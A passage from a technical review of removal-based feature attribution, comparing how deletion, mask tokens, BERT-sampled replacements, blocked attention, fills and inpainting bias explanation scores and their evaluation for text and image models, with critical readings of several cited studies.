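The products add up to an average of 0.613, so "masterpiece" raised the probability by 0.98 - 0.613 = 0.367. That difference is the score in OLM, Harbecke and Alt's method, which estimates the average by drawing 100 replacements from BERT. Kim and colleagues instead subtract log-odds, $\log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}$, which gives 4.95 here. They skip any replacement word with a likelihood below 0.00001, because BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens.

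A replacement word also adds its own meaning, which can change the prediction. Harbecke and Alt compared seven methods for explaining why RoBERTa classified the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. Only OLM and a variant of it gave "forced" a high score. BERT's suggested replacements for "forced" included "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful", which each cut the probability of "negative" to below 0.001, while "cold" and "old" left it at about 1.

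Harbecke and Alt present this as sensitivity that the other methods miss. But "wonderful, familiar and thoroughly condescending" adds praise to the review, which deleting "forced" would not do. Replacing "forced" with the adjectives BERT expected there changed the prediction a lot, while deleting it apparently changed the prediction little.

Deleting a word and replacing it often produce different scores. On MNLI's sentence pairs, OLM's scores had an average correlation of 0.60 with those from deletion. The correlation was 0.52 on film reviews and 0.25 on CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The low figure for CoLA makes sense because a deletion that makes a sentence ungrammatical also changes its correct label. The correlations don't show which method is right, and Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that no general test could settle that.

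### Tests that favour their own kind of removal

Kim and colleagues reported that input marginalisation beat leave-one-out with padding or unknown tokens, but they used only one dataset and one test, and did not include plain deletion. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) reproduced the result and then checked it much more thoroughly.

They trained BERT classifiers on three datasets: SST-2, e-SNLI (sentence pairs with human explanations) and MultiRC (questions about a paragraph). Texts in the first two average 20 to 24 tokens, while those in MultiRC average about 300. They used six tests:

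1. Delete the highest-scoring tokens one at a time, up to 20 percent of the text, and measure the area under the curve of the model's confidence.
2. Do the same, but replace each token with BERT's top suggestion.
3. Delete the highest-scoring tokens from the training and test data, retrain the classifier and measure its accuracy (ROAR).
4. Do the same with BERT's suggestions in place of deletion.
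5. Compare the highlighted words with those that people marked.
6. Randomise the classifier's last layer and check that the scores change.

The first two tests gave opposite answers. Lower is better in every row:

| Data and test | Marginalisation | Padding token | Unknown token | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, test deletes words | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | **0.424** |
| SST-2, test uses BERT's words | **0.492** | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
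| e-SNLI, test deletes words | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | **0.251** |
| e-SNLI, test uses BERT's words | **0.282** | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |

Marginalisation ranked first whenever the test replaced words with BERT's suggestions and last whenever it deleted them. On SST-2, the dataset for which Kim and colleagues had reported results, its lead over padding was only 0.005. The pattern was the same with RoBERTa's suggestions. Pham and colleagues point out that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and insertion have the same weakness in principle, since they also depend on a particular way of removing words.

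The other four tests gave marginalisation no clear advantage. On SST-2, Pham and colleagues made six ROAR comparisons, with 10, 20 or 30 percent of the words deleted or replaced. The only statistically significant difference favoured leave-one-out. Deleting 10 percent of the words lowered accuracy to 74.6 percent with leave-one-out's ranking and 76.2 percent with marginalisation's (p = 0.037). If the six comparisons were independent, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

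Leave-one-out by deletion also matched the words people had marked better than marginalisation did, which is evidence only of plausibility. Its overlap with those words was 0.276 against 0.238 on film reviews, and 0.089 against 0.044 on MultiRC.

The randomisation test is harder to interpret than Pham and colleagues suggest. On SST-2, 71 percent of leave-one-out scores changed sign when they randomised the last layer, compared with 62 percent for marginalisation, and they count the higher figure as better. But a new score unrelated to the old one would change sign about half the time, so it isn't clear why 71 percent is better than 62. Leave-one-out scores also changed more in size, though they were larger to begin with.

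To save time, Pham and colleagues averaged over BERT's ten most likely words instead of every word above Kim and colleagues' cut-off. This barely changed the results of the first two tests, but the heatmaps had an average correlation of only 0.72 with those from the original method. Their experiments give strong evidence that removal tests favour explanation methods that remove words in the same way as the test, reasonable evidence that marginalisation is no better than deletion, and little evidence that it is worse.

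### Why predictable words get little credit

Pham and colleagues also found a problem in the method itself. One review calls a film "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". When "stepping" is hidden, BERT gives it a likelihood of 0.979 and the next most likely word, "rolling", only 0.005, so nearly all of the average comes from the original sentence.

Let $q$ be the likelihood of the original word and $\bar f$ the classifier's average output over all the other words, weighted by likelihood. The score is then

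$$f(x) - \big[q\,f(x) + (1-q)\,\bar f\,\big] = (1-q)\,\big[f(x) - \bar f\,\big]$$

For "stepping", $1 - q$ is 0.021, and the score cannot exceed this even if replacing "stepping" with any other word changes the classifier's output from 1 to 0. This limit depends only on BERT, so it holds for any classifier, including one that relies entirely on "stepping".

BERT's first guess for a removed word was the original 49 percent of the time on film reviews, 59 percent on e-SNLI and 65 percent on MultiRC. In those cases, it gave the original word an average likelihood of between 0.81 and 0.86. Pham and colleagues conclude that words BERT guesses correctly typically can't score above about 0.19.

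The limit holds exactly for OLM, which subtracts probabilities, but not for Kim and colleagues' method, which uses log-odds. Suppose a classifier gives the original review a probability of 0.999 and gives zero to every version without "stepping". The average probability is 0.978, so the odds fall from 999 to about 45, and the log-odds score is about 4.5. A very confident classifier could therefore give a predictable word a high score. In Pham and colleagues' examples, though, the scores of words like "stepping" stayed near zero, even after they randomised the last layer three times.

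Marginalisation's near-zero score for "stepping" is defensible as a measure of information, because the word adds almost nothing to what the rest of the sentence reveals. Leave-one-out with conditional removal usually gives this result. But someone who sees "stepping" unmarked in a heatmap will probably conclude that the classifier ignored the word.

Leaving the original word out of the average doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining candidates are all very unlikely and the classifier would mostly receive odd phrases such as "a good casting stone". Hiding "stepping" and "stone" together seems better, because BERT can no longer infer either word from the other. Pham and colleagues also suggest that marginalisation may be more useful for phrases than for single words.

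Shilpika and colleagues' scores for generated text have a similar limit. Their method also averages the response's probability over possible replacements, including the original token with weight $q$. This average is therefore at least $q$ times the response's original probability, so the score can be at most $-\log q$. A token as predictable as "stepping" could score no more than 0.021. Negative scores have no matching limit, so the method can show that a predictable token made a response much less likely, but not much more likely.

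### Why replacements helped LIME

BERT's suggestions improved LIME, which removes about half the words in each altered copy, but did not improve leave-one-out. Pham and colleagues filled every gap in LIME's copies with BERT's top suggestion and ran three versions of ROAR, the third using a BERT they had trained further on film reviews. In each version, at all three levels of removal, removing words according to the new rankings lowered accuracy more than using LIME's original rankings.

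The improvement ranged from 0.1 to 6.6 percentage points. The largest gap is a little suspicious because, with LIME's original ranking, deleting 30 percent of the words instead of 20 raised accuracy from 75.3 to 77.5 percent, and removing more evidence should not help a classifier. Agreement with the words people had marked got slightly worse.

Pham and colleagues explain the difference by how much damage there is to repair. This table shows the fall in each classifier's accuracy, in percentage points:

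| Alteration | Film reviews | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one token | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| Replace one token with BERT's suggestions | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Delete about half the tokens (LIME) | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

When only one word is missing, BERT has little to repair and often puts the same word back. When half the words are missing, the text is badly damaged and BERT has less context to guess from, so it probably restores the original words less often. This explanation is plausible, but accuracy is a crude measure of damage because a deletion can change a classifier's confidence without changing its answer. Leave-one-out scores measure those changes in confidence.

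### Blocking attention

In a transformer, each token gets information from other tokens through attention. Blocking attention to a word leaves it in the input but stops every other token from getting information from it. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta et al., 2026) proves that this is the same as deleting the word and leaving the other tokens at their original positions.

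An attention head is one of several units in each layer that collect this information. Its output at position $t$ is a weighted average:

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_j m_j\, e^{a_{tj}}\, u_j}{\sum_j m_j\, e^{a_{tj}}}$$

Here $u_j$ is the information from token $j$, and $a_{tj}$ measures how relevant token $j$ is to token $t$. The sums run over the tokens that $t$ can attend to. The factor $m_j$ is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes token $j$ from both sums.

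The proof goes through the network layer by layer:

1. Before the first layer, every remaining token has the same embedding and position code in both versions, one with attention blocked and one with the word deleted.
2. In the first layer, the blocked word contributes to neither sum, so each remaining token computes the same average in both versions.
3. All other operations in the layer act on one position at a time, so they can't bring the blocked word back.
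4. The remaining tokens therefore enter the next layer with identical values, and the argument repeats until the last layer.

The network still computes values for the blocked word, but no other token reads them.

The word has to be removed from both sums. Suppose $e^{a_{tj}}$ is 1, 1, 2 and 4 for "It", "'s", "a" and "masterpiece", so their shares of attention are 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Removing "masterpiece" from both sums gives the others 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, as if the word had never been there. Setting its share to zero after the division would instead leave the others with only half of the total, which weakens the signal.

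The attention block must also cover every head and layer. Otherwise, a neighbouring token can pick up the word's information in an early layer and pass it along in a later one. Every token also needs at least one token left to attend to, such as the start-of-text marker, or the softmax denominator would be zero.

Liaw and colleagues also let $m_j$ take values between 0 and 1, so they can calculate the derivative of the output as a token fades out. They use these derivatives to estimate the leave-one-out effects of all tokens in a prompt. If the model responds smoothly enough, the number of model runs depends on the required accuracy, not on the prompt's length. They tested this on a small Llama model with only 12 passages, and they say that removing each passage in turn might be faster in that setting.

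### Masking and omission in language models

Ordinary deletion also shifts the positions of the words that follow. This may be trivial for one word, but it could matter for whole passages. In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) compared deletion with blocked attention on 325 claims from student essays, each supported by two premises. They call deletion "omission" and blocked attention "masking", although no mask token is involved.

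They measured how much each premise helped a Llama model with 3 billion parameters predict the claim, in bits per token. If $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the contributions of the two premises alone and $I_{12}$ is their joint contribution, their measure of synergy works out as

$$\text{synergy} = I_{12} - \max(I_1, I_2)$$

It is positive if both premises together help more than the better one alone. The averages were:

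| Quantity (bits per token) | Omission | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| First premise alone | 0.84 | 6.68 |
| Second premise alone | 0.82 | 6.51 |
| Both premises | 1.34 | 6.74 |
| Synergy | +0.32 | -0.09 |

The two methods agreed on the sign of the synergy for only 41 percent of the claims. With masking, the researchers would have reached the opposite conclusion about whether premises work together.

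Goodall and colleagues attribute the increase to the claim's position. A hidden premise still takes up space, so the claim begins later in the input. That may be part of the reason, but it seems unlikely to explain an increase of more than five bits, because Llama models encode the distance between tokens, and moving a whole claim does not change the distances within it. All three contributions also rose by similar amounts, which suggests that the cause is their shared baseline, the prediction with both premises hidden. If that prediction was unusually poor under masking, every contribution measured against it would look larger.

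The methods also differed in whether one premise could attend to the other. As Goodall and colleagues describe masking, neither premise could attend to the other, even when the claim could attend to both. Under omission, the second premise could attend to the first. Masking may therefore have removed some of the joint effect that the synergy measure was meant to detect. Liaw and colleagues' proof supports looking for causes like these, because it shows that completely blocking attention to a word differs from deleting it only in the positions of the remaining words.

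The omission result also needs caution, because a positive synergy alone is weak evidence that two premises support each other. When Goodall and colleagues paired claims with premises from unrelated essays, the average synergy was even higher, at 0.51. They attribute this to how their measure divides up information.

They recommend omission for independent texts and masking for conversations. Deleting one speaker's messages from a conversation would leave replies without the messages they answer and change how the model processes everything that follows. Their conversation method therefore blocks access to the speaker's earlier messages only when the model processes the next message. Other people's replies can still contain information from the hidden messages, so the score measures the speaker's direct influence, not the effect of deleting the speaker.

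### What a mask token means to a model

A mask token is a vocabulary entry with its own embedding, and a network learns how to respond to it only from training texts that contain it. BERT learned to guess the words behind its mask tokens, so for BERT the token means roughly "a word belongs here", which isn't quite the same as the word being absent. If someone masks "stone" in "a good stepping stone", BERT may reconstruct the word internally, and the classifier may then recover much of the information the mask was supposed to remove.

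Most generative language models are trained to predict the next token, without a mask token. If a user types one into the prompt, the model may split it into ordinary pieces of text, which mean whatever similar text meant in the training data. If a researcher adds a new token without training the model on it, the token's embedding is arbitrary. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes this argument about arbitrary masks and zero vectors. Its model, Steerling-8B, avoids the problem because it was trained on texts with anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked.

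In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) say instead that replacing a word with a mask token removes its meaning without creating out-of-distribution input. For example, they mask "green" in "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. They use this method on 50 open language models.

An earlier experiment makes that hard to believe for models in general. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, removed 10 to 50 percent of the tokens from film reviews and gave the results to two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if the model found it less probable than 99 percent of the original reviews. The ranges cover three ways of choosing which tokens to remove:

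| Removal | Fine-tuned on film reviews | General instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.3 to 2.3% | 19.9 to 81.4% |
| Unknown token | 0.6 to 1.8% | 97.3 to 99.8% |
| Mask token | 0 to 0.5% | 93.3 to 98.5% |
| Blocked attention | 0 to 0.1% | 62.6 to 80.9% |
| Words from a trained editor model | 0.4 to 2.0% | 1.3 to 10.9% |

For the instruction-following version, almost every text with mask tokens was out-of-distribution. The rankings of explanation methods also changed with the kind of removal for this version, but largely agreed for the fine-tuned one.

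The low figures for the fine-tuned version could mean that it handles mask tokens well, or only that it has become worse at detecting them. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language that a model needs to recognise odd text.

Their preferred solution is the editor, a second language model that rewrites the marked words and produces natural text. They train it to fill in hidden words using the rest of the text and its label, but in the test they give it a different label from the one predicted by the model being explained. The results therefore show whether changing those words can change that model's answer, but not what it would do without them.

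The disagreement matters for Qin and colleagues' main result. They found that trivial changes to a prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers", altered 60 to 80 percent of the strongest interactions between words even when the model's answer stayed the same. They interpret this as hidden instability in the models. But they calculate the interactions from prompts with every possible combination of words masked, so some of the instability could come from how the models respond to many mask tokens. A simple check would be to insert mask tokens into complete prompts, without replacing any words, and measure how much the output changes.

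## Ways to remove part of an image, and the bias they cause

Because most image networks need a value for every pixel, removing part of an image usually means painting over it. If the mask $M$ is 1 at the removed pixels and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot r$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $r$ is the fill.

Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, compared six fills on 100 microscope images of lymph-node tissue containing tumours. In four rounds, they covered more and more of the regions that heatmaps marked as important. They then measured how different each result looked from the original with LPIPS, a distance that compares the features another network computes from the two images. The last column gives the distance after the fourth round, where 0 means no difference:

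| Fill | What goes in the gap | What it adds or leaves | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Zeros | A dark shape with sharp edges | 0.557 |
| Noise | Random draws from the image's own pixel values | A speckled texture | 0.462 |
| Noisy linear imputation | A weighted mix of surrounding pixels, plus a little noise | A smooth, blurry patch | 0.454 |
| Mean colour | The average colour of the dataset | A flat shape, often greyish | 0.452 |
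| Blur | A smoothed copy of the region | The rough shape and colours of what was there | 0.390 |
| Inpainting | New content from a generative model | New textures or objects, possibly the removed object again | 0.218 |

A small distance is not always good, because an untouched image would score 0. Blur comes second partly because it removes less. When Jain and colleagues blurred entire ImageNet photographs, they could still roughly tell what the pictures showed.

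"Setting pixels to zero" can also mean making them either black or the average colour. Many image programs subtract the average colour before the network runs, so a pixel set to zero after that step has the average colour.

### Crosswords and mazes

To measure how much a fill distorts predictions, Jain and colleagues removed patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. A standard 224-pixel image contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, with ViT-S, a transformer with 22 million. They painted the removed patches black for ResNet-50 and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S.

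When some patches of a flatworm photograph were blacked out, ResNet-50 classified the image as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. ViT-S classified it as "flatworm" or "sea slug".

The same drift appeared across the dataset. ImageNet has equal numbers of test photographs in each class, so a good network predicts each of the 1,000 classes about equally often. When a random half of each image was blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while ViT-S's predictions stayed evenly spread.

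ResNet-50's predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. They judged relevance from a ResNet-50's gradients, which are a crude measure, but removing patches at random had a similar effect. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones, as measured by WordNet, a database that links related concepts.

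Four other convolutional networks behaved much like ResNet-50. Filling the patches with the mean colour, a random colour or coloured noise made little difference. Blur reduced the drift but did not eliminate it. Very large patches also reduced the drift.

However, a 56-pixel patch covers a sixteenth of the image and could hide a dog's whole face, so you can't tell from its score which part of the face mattered. A 16-pixel patch covers only half a percent of the image, and removing it may not change the model's output because the neighbouring patches show the same fur.

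Jain and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which they removed people from 21,634 photographs in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The networks had to list every object in the picture. Removing the people changed the list of other objects more for ResNet-50 than for ViT-S. Some of those changes may have been legitimate, since a person holding an object is a clue to what the object is.

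### When the mask is evidence

A photograph covered in small black squares does look a bit like a crossword. Balasubramanian and Feizi, in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested how much the shape of the removed pieces matters. They removed random pieces of ImageNet photographs and plotted ResNet-50's accuracy against the fraction removed. The table gives the area under that curve for squares and for two kinds of superpixel:

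| Removal | 16-pixel squares | SLIC superpixels | Quickshift superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.347 | 0.395 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.418 | 0.463 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.542 | 0.551 |

Layer masking, the paper's own method, keeps the network from processing the removed area. With black or grey fills, removing squares harmed the network's predictions far more than removing superpixels did, but with layer masking the shape hardly mattered. This suggests that much of the harm came from the pattern of squares rather than the missing content.

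The effect of removal order supports the same conclusion. Removing the most important patches first should do the most harm and so give the smallest area, but with black squares the area was 0.340 in that order and only 0.181 in random order. Important patches tend to be next to each other, so blacking them out makes one large black region instead of a grid.

A mask cut to an object's outline can reveal even more about the object. Blacking out a pair of sunglasses exactly along their edges leaves a black shape that looks like sunglasses. If a network still predicts "sunglasses", it may seem to rely on the surrounding face when it is actually using the shape of the mask.

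To measure how much a mask's outline helps the network, Balasubramanian and Feizi masked the main object in each photograph, then cut the mask into quarters and moved each to the opposite corner. The rearranged mask covers the same area in the same colour but no longer has the object's outline. They took a larger difference in accuracy between the two versions as a sign that the outline helped less. For sunglasses and obelisks, the difference was much smaller with black or grey masks than with layer masking, so the outline of the black and grey masks was apparently helping the network.

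The difference alone isn't conclusive, because the broken mask leaves part of the object visible, and layer masking makes better use of whatever is visible. The results with the whole object masked are stronger evidence. Layer masking, which otherwise preserved accuracy best, gave the lowest average accuracy there, which makes sense if the other methods were revealing the object's class.

The fill colour can also cause bias in the opposite direction. With a black fill, ResNet-50 often misclassified a prairie grouse as a black grouse, and a bee-eater as a kite or vulture. The drop in the score for the correct class then overstates how much the network relied on the bird's own features.

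The outline of the removed area can also distort tests of explanations. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes a network trained only on black-and-white masks made from heatmaps. It predicted the class almost as well as a network given the masked photographs. This is a serious problem for remove-and-retrain, because the retrained network can learn to predict the class from the masks. A fixed fill colour makes the mask easy to recover, so the paper proposes noisy linear imputation to hide it.

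### LIME with eight fill colours

LIME repeatedly hides random parts of an image, so any distortion from the fill affects its scores. Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the two lists of top-scoring patches by dividing the number of patches in both lists by the number in either. The lists overlapped little more than random ones would, and two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share only about two.

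All eight colours are extreme, so explanations made with two milder fills, such as grey and blur, might agree more. Some of the disagreement could also come from LIME's random sampling, since 1,000 altered copies is not many for scoring 196 patches. Running LIME twice with the same colour but different samples would show how much.

Dropping tokens makes the fill colour irrelevant, so the explanations for ViT-S could not differ between colours. This agreement results from the method, so it is not evidence that the explanations are right.

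A second experiment bears more directly on faithfulness. In the top-k test, researchers remove the $k$ highest-scoring patches and count how often the prediction changes. Jain and colleagues compared four sources of scores for each network:

1. LIME on the network itself.
2. LIME on a network of the same design, trained with a different random seed.
3. LIME on the other kind of network.
4. Random scores.

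On ResNet-50, all four explanations changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the real ones did no better than random ones. On ViT-S, the network's own explanation did best, followed by its twin's, while the other two had little effect. Another explanation method, which searches for a small mask that lowers the class score, also did no better than random scores on ResNet-50.

This result could mean that LIME's scores for ResNet-50 were poor, or that black patches changed the predictions so readily that good and bad scores gave similar test results. Balasubramanian and Feizi's results suggest that poor scores were at least part of the problem. They made LIME explanations of ResNet-50 with three kinds of removal, then tested all of them by painting the top 20 patches grey. Accuracy fell to 0.701 for scores made with black, 0.609 for grey and 0.334 for layer masking. Removal tests usually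 favour scores made with the same kind of removal, but here the layer masking scores did better than the grey ones even though the test used grey.

Retraining also helped ResNet-50. When Jain and colleagues trained it on images with half the patches blacked out, its predictions changed much less often as patches were removed, and its own LIME explanation scored best in the top-k test. Retraining ViT-S with dropped tokens made little difference.

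Black patches harmed ViT-S much less than they harmed ResNet-50, and dropping tokens instead improved its results further. The network's design or training must account for the advantage it had even with black patches.

### Measuring missingness bias

Missingness bias is a systematic shift in predictions caused by how features are removed. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it by comparing how often the model gives each answer before and after removal. If $p_c$ is the share of complete inputs for which the model's top answer is class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share after random removal, the measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

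$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

It is zero when the shares are the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose a classifier calls 50 of 100 brain scans "tumour" and 50 "healthy". After masking, it calls 20 "tumour" and 80 "healthy". The bias is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.376 - 0.183 \approx 0.19$$

in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

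The measure misses changes that cancel out. If masking turned all 50 "tumour" answers into "healthy" and all 50 "healthy" answers into "tumour", the split would still be 50/50 and the bias would be zero, although every answer had changed. Anyone using the measure should therefore also report how often individual predictions change.

The measure can also report a bias where there is none. Suppose 50 of the 100 scans contain a tumour and the masks happen to hide it in 30 of them. An ideal classifier would find the 20 visible tumours. In each of the other 80 scans, it would put the probability of a hidden tumour at 30/80, or 0.375, so it would label them all "healthy". The split is again 20/80 and the measure gives 0.19, even though this classifier has made the best possible use of the visible information.

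The problem comes from counting only top answers. The ideal classifier's average probability of "tumour" is $(20 \times 1 + 80 \times 0.375)/100 = 0.5$, which equals the share of scans with a tumour. Measuring bias with average probabilities instead of top answers would give zero for this classifier.

Sridhar and colleagues found evidence that masking distorts predictions on brain scans. Predictions still drifted towards "healthy" when the researchers avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be. In one example, the classifier changed its answer from "tumour" to "healthy" although the tumour remained visible. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, likewise found that the input alterations used to produce explanations systematically make models' probabilities unreliable.

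### Layer masking

Convolutional networks can't drop tokens, but Balasubramanian and Feizi found a way to come close. Their method carries a mask through the network along with the image:

1. Just inside the masked area, fill each position with the average of its visible neighbours. Repeat until the filled strip is as wide as the layer's filter.
2. Run the layer as usual.
3. Mark each output position as visible if the filter covered at least one visible input there, and discard the rest.
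4. Repeat for the next layer with the new mask. When the network finally averages over the whole image, correct for the share of positions that are masked.

The strip prevents sharp edges. If the masked area were set to zero, filters that detect edges would respond strongly along its border. Averaged over several shapes and orders of removal, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.560 for the full method, 0.450 with zeros instead of the strip, and 0.440 for plain grey. Nearly all the improvement over grey therefore depended on removing the edges.

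Layer masking kept ResNet-50 above 70 percent accuracy when half of an image's 16-pixel patches were missing. The method requires no retraining and works for masks of any shape, whereas dropping tokens can only remove whole patches. But transformers trained with strong data augmentation were still more robust, and layer masking requires access to the network's internals.

Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested a ResNet-50 whose training images had included grey patches. It handled grey fills well, but for classes such as sunglasses it still seemed to use the outline of the mask. Training on masked images can get a model used to a fill colour without stopping it from using the mask's shape as a clue to the class.

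### Filling the gap with realistic content

Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap with something that looks natural, much as BERT can fill a gap in a sentence. Like BERT, it may put back the feature that was removed, for example by generating a new snout where a dog's snout was cut out.

In *Inpainting the Gaps*, Badisa and Channappayya (2024) tried six inpainting models for removing parts of objects, such as an animal's head, from real photographs. Two of the models redrew the missing part. They chose another, MI-GAN, which blended the gap into the background. This also removed the part's outline, which a plain mask would have left in place.

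They scored each part by adding up its pixel values in a heatmap, then checked whether the ranking matched the drops in the network's output when each part was removed. On a standard vision transformer, the best explanation method scored 71.24 out of 100, equivalent to an average rank correlation of only 0.42. The weakest scored 65.24, or 0.30. One method did best in tests with masks but not with inpainting, and they conclude that masking had favoured it. That is plausible, but their results include no random heatmaps, so it's hard to tell which ranking of the methods is more accurate.

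Afshar and colleagues removed tumours by filling them with healthy tissue from a diffusion model trained only on healthy samples. They report that this inpainting raised the accuracy of their evaluation from 42 to 71 percent. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* warns that filling a region with a solid colour creates non-tissue shapes that distort the scores.

Those percentages are less impressive than they sound. The researchers ranked seven explanation methods by how well their heatmaps overlapped with tumour outlines drawn by experts. Ranking the methods using inpainting put five of the seven in the same positions, compared with three for the best other fill. But five of the methods had almost identical overlaps, between 0.644 and 0.648, so their order is probably mostly chance. The other two had clearly different overlaps, and every fill, including black,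 correctly ranked one of them first and the other last. Agreement with experts' outlines also tests plausibility, not faithfulness.

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, use inpainting to add evidence for another class. If a network's first choice is "dog" and its second is "cat", they take the patches that a heatmap marks as most important for "dog" and prompt the image generator Stable Diffusion to fill them with a cat. The heatmap passes if the network's answer changes to "cat". A change to an unrelated answer such as "jigsaw puzzle", which masking can cause, doesn't count.

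This test separated real heatmaps from random ones on all four networks tested. Deleting pixels often failed on each of them, and filling with the mean colour often failed on the three convolutional networks. For convolutional networks, the older tests ranked SmoothGrad first, which produces scattered heatmaps, while the new test ranked methods with more compact heatmaps higher.

That preference may partly reflect what the generator can draw. Cohen and colleagues say they use patches because Stable Diffusion struggles to fill isolated pixels, but scattered patches may still be harder to turn into a cat than one solid region. They also give a successful change more weight if the same explanation method highlights the right regions for "cat" afterwards, so each method affects its own score. Their ranking matched people's preferences better than the older tests did, but people may simply like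 compact heatmaps.

In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used inpainting to explain a model that detects harbour seals in drone photographs from Glacier Bay, Alaska. When they replaced the seals with ice or water, the detector found nothing in 36 of 44 photographs. When they pasted the original seals onto new backgrounds, detections disappeared in only 42 of 660 images. Together, these results are good evidence that the detector relied mainly on the seals.

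Replacing the seals with boats worked less well. Only 20 of the 44 edits produced a plausible boat, and the detector still found a seal in half of those. The researchers suggest that the detector confuses the textures and contours of boats and seals. But two similar-looking replacements could produce opposite results, so single edits are weak evidence.

Inpainting is also slow. Generating 50,000 Stable Diffusion images reportedly takes five days on one high-end processor, or about nine seconds per image. At that speed, a RISE heatmap with 8,000 masks would take about 19 hours. Newer generators are faster, but inpainting is still better suited to checking a few important regions than to producing every heatmap.

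### MCal

Sridhar and colleagues leave both the image and the network alone and correct the network's outputs. Their method, MCal, takes the logits $z$ that a model computes for a masked input and applies a linear correction:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

The correction uses a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$, chosen so that the corrected prediction for the masked input matches the model's original prediction for the complete input. Suppose masking adds 2 to the "healthy" logit of every brain scan, which multiplies the odds of "healthy" by about 7.4. Using $b$ to subtract 2 from that logit removes the shift.

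Fitting $W$ and $b$ is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Training took at most five seconds in their tests. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each level of removal, such as 10 or 20 percent, because the bias usually depends on how much of the image is missing.

They tested MCal on eight medical datasets:

- For images (brain scans, chest X-rays and breast tissue), they used a vision transformer and painted patches black.
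- For two sets of written medical questions, they used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS".
- For three sets of tabular data, they used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and replaced values with the average.

The table gives the remaining missingness bias, where lower is better. "Other fill" means the mean colour for images and deletion for text. "Built-in" means that the transformers block attention to the missing parts and XGBoost uses its own method for missing values.

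| Data | Unchanged | Other fill | Built-in | Retrained | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.140 | **0.0007** | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.150 | 0.027 | **0.0088** |
| Breast tissue | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.154 | 0.022 | **0.0043** |
| MedQA (questions) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.027 | 0.170 | **0.0009** |
| MedMCQA (questions) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.140 | 0.152 | **0.0090** |
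| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.0056 | **0.0050** |
| Breast cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.213 | 0.0057 | **0.00002** |
| Fetal heart monitoring (table) | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.285 | 0.0066 | **0.0034** |

For tables, the other fill is listed as the average too, although its results differ from those of the unchanged model.

Retraining did better only on brain scans, where its remaining bias was about a tenth of MCal's. But MCal had the advantage of using a separate correction for each level of removal, while retraining produced one model for all levels. With a single correction, MCal usually did worse than retraining. In longer training runs on the tabular data, either method could do better.

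Blocking attention barely helped with the medical images and made the result for brain scans slightly worse. This seems to contradict Jain and colleagues, who found that dropping tokens nearly eliminated the drift on ImageNet. The measure may explain part of the difference. If the missing patches contain the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer, but the measure counts the shift towards it as bias.

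The same weakness can make MCal look better than it is. Changing $b$ can restore the original split between "tumour" and "healthy" without the model classifying any more scans correctly for the right reason. The measured bias could therefore fall almost to zero while many individual answers remained wrong. Sridhar and colleagues also checked accuracy for this reason, and report that it improved at every level of removal.

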